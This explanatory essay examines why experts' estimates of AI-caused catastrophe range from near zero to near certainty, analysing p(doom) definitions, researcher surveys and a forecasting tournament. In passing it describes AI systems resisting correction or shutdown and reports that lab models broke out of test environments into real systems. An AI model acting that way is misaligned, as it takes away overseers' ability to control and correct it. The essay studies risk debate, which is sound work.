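# Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk, and whether it shows that the field is immature

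## What the experts disagree about

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Some of the best-known people in the field think this is quite likely, while others with the same training find the idea close to absurd. They also disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, how soon, and whether anyone could prevent it. The disagreement is clearest in their probability estimates, which range from almost zero to almost one.

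Most of the worry is about AI systems that do not exist yet. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths to disaster. People could use very capable AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or they could lose control of the AI itself. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and a *superintelligence* is a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A common fear is that AI will start to improve its own successors faster than anyone can follow, and produce a misaligned superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

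### What counts as doom

People in the field call their estimate a *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". It is a degree of belief expressed as a probability (a credence), not a measurement. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there are no past cases to count and no standard method of calculation. Each person bases their number on their own judgement of how soon powerful AI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Each person also decides what "doom" includes, which causes a good deal of confusion.

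*Extinction* means the death of all humans. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover. For example, people might live on for thousands of years under machines they cannot overrule. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

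Forecasting studies usually define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years. Grey and Segerie use about the same threshold and add that the survivors could eventually recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would therefore be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. A permanent AI takeover would be existential even if it killed nobody.

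Surveys of researchers have used a vaguer phrase, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so each respondent has to guess which outcomes besides extinction count.

The estimates of AI risk attributed to Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, vary widely, mostly because he was answering different questions. In one 2023 piece, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Only 22 of the 46 points came from AI taking over. The rest covered other harms from very fast change, such as more destructive wars. At about the same time, Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) reported his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans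 dead. Growiec and Prettner give his estimate as "about 50%".

The time span matters as much. Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after powerful AI first exists. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks there is an even chance of such AI by 2040 should give a 10% chance that most humans die this way by 2050, plus something for AI built during the 2040s. Other estimates start from today. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, is usually quoted at 10 to 20%, and in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that figure refers to extinction within three decades.

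Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four steps. Let *p₁* be the probability that AI able to outdo people at every economically valuable task arrives within the chosen period, *p₂* the probability that it then takes over the important decisions, and *p₃* the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does. Even an AI with good goals at the start could go wrong later if it resists correction, and *p₄* is the probability of that. Then:

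p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who knows nothing and puts every step at 0.5 gets 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. If an interviewer asks the same person to assume that the AI arrives, *p₁* becomes 1 and the answer doubles to 37.5%, even though the person hasn't changed their mind. Someone who is certain that such AI is coming, but fairly confident that people will stay in charge (*p₂* = 0.3, *p₃* = 0.3, *p₄* = 0.5), ends up at about 20%, close to the first figure. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations, and they know of no study that has asked experts for the separate steps. Still, the arithmetic suggests that two experts with the same p(doom) may agree on very little.

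### Who has said what

Lists of p(doom) figures circulate widely, and many trace back to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Growiec and Prettner took their figures from its list, and Grey and Segerie also drew on it. Such lists are useful for finding out who has commented, but they are less reliable as a record of what each person said.

Some entries are old. Growiec and Prettner write that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, "quotes 5-50%". Legg gave that range in 2011, for the period within a year of roughly human-level AI. He said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Other entries give a number for someone who declined to name one. Grey and Segerie list Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50%. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that, supposing the AI came very soon,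 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The 50% may just be the midpoint of that range. Hinton is at 10 to 20% on one list and 50% on the other because he has given both his own impression and a lower figure that allows for his colleagues' views.

The most extreme estimates need the most care. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* lists Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, at below 0.01%. In the statement that Scribner quotes, LeCun gives no percentage. He says that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At the other extreme, the figure given for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy differs in nearly every source. Windows Central reports 99.9%, from a podcast on which he discussed the next hundred years, Scribner reports 99.99%, and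 TechRadar reports 99.999999%. The first figure leaves humanity one chance in a thousand and the last leaves it one in a hundred million, though they look alike to most readers. It is hard to imagine what evidence about the future could justify choosing one over the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, is usually listed with a p(doom) above 95%. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, has a collection of quotations called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The collection also comes from campaigners, but it quotes people directly and gives the year. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares correct a claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of catastrophe, which they call "an insane degree of confidence". They also object to giving a single number. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe,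 or because they think it could but won't, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that listeners who confuse the two may give up on a preventable disaster.

Most lists put Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, alongside people whose estimates refer to extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many outcomes short of extinction.

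With those corrections, the range looks like this:

| Person | Year | Figure | Outcome and time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | below 0.01% | AI destroys humanity; no time span | TechRadar |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | above 10% | extinction within ten years | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | about 20% | "turns out catastrophic"; no time span | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
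| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly"; no time span | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | future irreversibly spoiled within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | above 80% | "p(doom)", undefined | If Anyone Builds It |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | no date | above 95% | "p(doom)", undefined | Grey and Segerie |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% | AI ends humanity, over about a century | Windows Central |

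Hardly any two rows describe the same event. Some of the spread would disappear if everyone answered the same question, but surely not all of it, because LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree under any definition. Individuals also change their estimates. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his own estimate had been about 20% two years earlier.

### Who counts as an expert

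"AI expert" can mean at least four sorts of people. Machine-learning researchers design and train the systems, but most of them don't study catastrophic risk. AI safety researchers study how the systems might fail or escape control, but many chose the work because they were already worried, which partly explains their high estimates. Company leaders see models before the public does, but they have a financial stake in them. Forecasters, including superforecasters, have a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, usually in geopolitics and economics. They may know little about AI, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to events decades away.

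The reported risk can depend on which of these groups is asked and which outcome they are asked about. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a project in which specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and trained forecasters put it below 1%. The same specialists gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100. A journalist could therefore cite this one study for either "experts say 12%" or "experts say under 1%".

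Selection can also be less visible. Yudkowsky and Soares note that all the researchers they quote signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so LeCun, who did not sign it, could not have been among them. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Inviting one different expert might have reversed that majority.

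### The events of September 2026

Until recently, this argument was confined to specialists. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that colleagues who saw the hazards carried on because a rival would move faster if they stopped, and argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for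 aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026). In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with the 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had already turned against data centres, and points out that a warning can spread like this whether it is true or false. Events that summer may also have mattered. Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. These disclosures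 were new evidence of a kind, but Hubinger's figure was not unusual and sits towards the low end of the table above.

Critics suspected a sales pitch meant to make the product sound powerful before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That explanation fits Coxon's case poorly, because he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, as he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

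Other specialists disagreed with one another. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), but insisted that AI was already doing harm. The computer scientist Cal Newport took a similar view in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport). He doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still wants companies to stop giving hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision. People with a low p(doom) can evidently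 still worry about AI. LeCun seemed more relaxed, and three weeks later he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about extinction.

People draw very different conclusions from a spread like this. Some think it means there is nothing to worry about, since nearly everyone who understands the technology would by now recognize a real danger. Others think that a field whose experts give estimates from one in ten thousand to near certainty is an immature science, and find it alarming that people in such a field are building such powerful things. Hinton said in August 2026 that anybody who gives these probabilities is "just making a wild guess", which suggests that neither the numbers nor the differences between them mean anything. The spread may also be ordinary disagreement, which is to be expected when informed people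 have to judge a future without precedent.

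## Surveys of AI researchers

Lists of well-known people's estimates leave out nearly everyone who works on AI, so several groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, runs the longest-running series, and has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its typical respondent puts the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. Other surveys seem to show that researchers are far more worried than that, or hardly worried at all. Much of the difference comes from whom the organisers asked and how they put the question.

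### One chance in twenty

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest AI Impacts survey in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of these roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about extreme outcomes. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

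For the other question, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. Respondents given the basic wording estimated how likely future advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and another covered only the next 100 years.

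| Outcome (2023 survey) | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

None of these survey questions is about extinction alone, so it is wrong to report that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to everybody dying. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind.

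The median was 10% on the loss-of-control wording and 5% on the basic wording, even though a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe from AI and so cannot be more likely. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. On the basic wording 47% did so, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control wording, and with samples of this size that difference could well be chance.

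The medians also show little of the spread in the answers. On the basic wording, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The mean was lower, at 9%, on the question with five outcomes, perhaps because people give the worst outcome a lower probability when all five have to add up to 100%.

Many respondents were also uncertain themselves, with almost two-thirds giving some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This helps explain why polls of general mood find much more optimism. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. Many of those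 optimists could also have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and the year by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers had apparently come to expect powerful AI sooner without expecting a worse result from it. The median was lower, at 2%, when another team asked 524 machine-learning authors nearly the same question in 2019.

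AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The results are headed *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that the expected dates became earlier again. Even these answers are now about two years old.

Researchers agree more about whether to prioritize safety research than about how likely a catastrophe is. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. However,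 55% believed that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

The respondents may not know how much they disagree with each other. In a 2024 preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report asking 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although respondents gave dates many decades apart.

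### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' different answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied (10%). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a safety fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements based on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

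Respondents who thought that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". This account of the dispute is quite persuasive, because whether an off switch is enough depends on whether the AI would try to stop people from using it.

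Field's survey doesn't show that the profession consists of two camps. Field found the two outlooks by correlating responses to statements, and the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between two extremes. Many respondents evidently held some of both views. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

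Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from machine learning. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of one of the safety ideas, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The people who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so Field suggests that anyone communicating the risks should begin by explaining the basic concepts clearly.

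That advice assumes that unworried researchers would worry more if they knew more, but the correlation can't establish this. The influence may run the other way, since people who take the danger seriously have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary. Knowing a subject's vocabulary also doesn't show that the subject is sound. People who can interpret a birth chart, for example, are more likely than most to believe in astrology. Field also found that the safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the harder machine-learning ideas, so a sceptic could just as easily conclude that the worried people don't understand how the systems work.

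The survey included very few safety researchers. Probably only seven rated the nine statements, since every average Field reports for their agreement is a multiple of one-seventh.

In a much larger survey by AI Impacts, Grace asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as everybody else. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Ignorance therefore does not seem to explain most of the disagreement, although someone can think about a subject a lot without knowing its literature.

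### Worries that researchers name themselves

Grace and Field both raised the idea of catastrophe with their respondents, but a team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Few of them named extinction. The team's account, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this to mean that researchers on the whole are not concerned about extinction.

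When researchers are asked what worries them most, each names one worry, and most will choose something that is likely or already happening. Their answers therefore don't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably answer "misinformation".

AI Impacts' respondents would probably have answered UCL's open question in much the same way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern for the spread of false information, and 79% did for manipulation of public opinion, which ranked second. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked in the lower half of the list. If Grace had asked only UCL's question, these respondents might have looked just as unconcerned about extinction, but half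 of them put the probability of a comparable outcome at 5% or more. An open question is a good way to learn what is on researchers' minds, but it can't show how likely they consider outcomes they don't mention.

In 2022, another team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning, so some of those who disagreed may still have thought there was a small chance of such a catastrophe, and others no chance.

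In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

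Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two results measure different things. Grace and colleagues asked about the speed of AI progress overall, and a person might want medical AI to advance faster while development of the largest models pauses. Some people also want a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or misinformation, so wanting one doesn't imply a high p(doom).

### Who is in the sample

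Survey results probably depend more on who is invited than on anything else. In February 2026, people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be made public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The published figures are not specific to AI, though most respondents were surely thinking of it. The respondents also expected powerful AI much sooner, with a median date of 2033 for an even chance of human-level AI.

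*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from people who attended a public event about AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' basic wording. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Some of the gap may come from small changes to the question, the use of ranges instead of free numbers, or the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who attend an event like this are likely to be worried already.

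The median estimate is 5% for conference authors, 25% for safety leaders and about 50% for an interested audience. It isn't obvious which group to trust. Safety leaders know the arguments best, but many were drawn to the subject because they were worried. Conference authors were not selected for their views on risk, but only about one in ten reported a particular interest in the subject.

In Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. One reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have given lower answers if they had. On the basic wording of the question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be only 7% (0.15 × 47). If all of them would have done so, it would be 92%.

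Even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would change the headline result. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share across both groups would be 0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48 = 49.5%, and the median would fall below 5%.

Grace has fairly good reasons to think that the real difference between respondents and non-respondents is small. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, which should attract some who don't care about the topic. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first came up on the third page, and Grace thinks many of them had left by then. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave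 the same median as everyone else. One of the larger differences AI Impacts found in participation by background would lower the survey's estimates of the risk, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates when they did.

These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they can't exclude a difference of ten points. The problem is worse for the UCL survey, which had a response rate of 4% according to AI Impacts, though AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey.

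### What the question suggests

Other critics think the questionnaire itself produces the worry. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of the questions in the AI Impacts survey seemed to come from the standpoint of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement say its interest in speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

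A question can suggest an answer in several ways. Mentioning extinction brings to mind an outcome the respondent might never have considered. Asking for a probability implies that the event is worth estimating, and most people are reluctant to write zero. The question with five outcomes also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which raises the answers of anyone who doubts that it will.

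Grace replies first to the concern that some people might have quit the survey in annoyance. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and another 5%, again the least worried, skipped the later extinction question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers given, where the answer is still 5%.

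Grace also points to the different versions of the questions. Half of the respondents saw a list of everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The median answers to the three wordings of the extinction question were 5%, 10% and 5%, and the median for the separate question with five outcomes, which everybody received, was also 5%. If the answers depended heavily on small details of phrasing, they should have varied more.

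This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question or a wave of protest produced the result. It only partly answers Dietterich's objection, because every version mentions extinction at some point and asks for a number. Comparing the versions can show whether it matters how a question raises the subject, but not what respondents would have said unprompted. The UCL result suggests that most would have talked about something else.

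### Percentages and odds

People's probability estimates can depend heavily on the format in which they give them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on college-educated members of the public. One group gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

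This might happen because, on a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, and 5% feels like a way of saying "very unlikely". People who have just read about lightning start from much smaller numbers, and may ask themselves whether AI is really thousands of times more likely to kill everyone than lightning is to kill them. But the second group received both the examples and the new format, so the comparison can't separate their effects or show which group was closer to the truth. The lightning example could pull estimates too low, just as the percentage scale could pull them too high.

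Grace thinks AI researchers probably do not make the same mistake. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole percentage, should write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. If coming across other small risks generally led people to lower their estimates, those who had thought about the subject for longer should have given lower ones, but in AI Impacts' data they gave slightly higher ones.

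Grace adds that only one study seems to have found the effect. These arguments are sensible, but researchers could settle the matter more directly by giving the lightning example to half of the next survey's respondents. Until someone does, the gap between 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' results matters much less than the possibility that all the estimates are skewed.

### From opinions to the risk itself

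AI Impacts' respondents give inconsistent answers when they predict dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people in which year high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and asked others how probable it was by certain fixed years. Answers to the first question put the 50% chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. Respondents also gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that they could do the same for every *occupation*.

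It is a little odd, then, that the same researchers give such steady answers about extinction. These answers may reflect a real opinion, or 5% may just be what a numerate person writes when they think something is unlikely but don't feel able to rule it out.

Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that the average of many poor guesses could still be a good one. This works when the errors are independent, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox and the high guesses cancel out the low ones. AI researchers have read the same papers and seen the same products, and none of them has observed a superintelligence. If they share a mistaken assumption, surveying a thousand more of them will make the average more precise but no more accurate.

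The surveys are much more reliable as a record of opinion than as a forecast. They show that some AI researchers do worry about existential risk, even allowing for a good deal of bias in who replied. Grace points out that people used to say none did, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The answers are equally inconsistent with the claim that most researchers expect doom. But whether 5% is too high or too low is a question about the future, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

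## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until the two groups converged on good estimates. They didn't converge, but they made many predictions about the next few years, some of which can now be checked.

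### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Accounts differ on whether there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but lists answers from 88 superforecasters on AI, so the first split must be right. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

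Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. In the second stage they discussed the questions in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. In the last stage each team read another team's reasoning, and everyone could change their forecasts one final time.

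The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, as they could with questions about 2024, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. For dates after 2030 they therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer those predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, to encourage people to improve each other's forecasts.

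These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

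The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The organisers counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Estimates also varied within each group. Hadshar reports separate medians for the people who were best at predicting others' answers. The median for the top five AI experts was 0.24%, so at least three of them gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster. The median for the top 16 superforecasters was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

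The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters evidently thought a risk below 1% was still worth addressing.

### Why nobody moved

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next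 few years. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The pattern in the forecasts also has a less troubling explanation. Anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's views is harder to explain away.

The tournament's format probably hindered discussion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for replies that they no longer clearly remembered their reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant wanted to discuss disagreements on calls because comment threads seemed inadequate. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the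 superforecasters.

Part of the disagreement may have come from differing views of how fragile the world is, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups were still furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Background probably mattered too, as about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the group's two sides started even further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.

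### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate when experts were scored only on questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

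Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four questions about AI tests, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them only 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters gave that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

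Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but this may not mean that they understand AI better or deserve more trust about extinction. Specialists may simply expect a lot from technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

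Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Whom to trust

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

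This matters to anyone who can't judge the arguments about AI directly and has to decide whose estimate to use. The obvious way to choose is by who has forecast accurately before. If the best short-term forecasters had mostly put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, or mostly at 10%, that would have been a reason to side with them.

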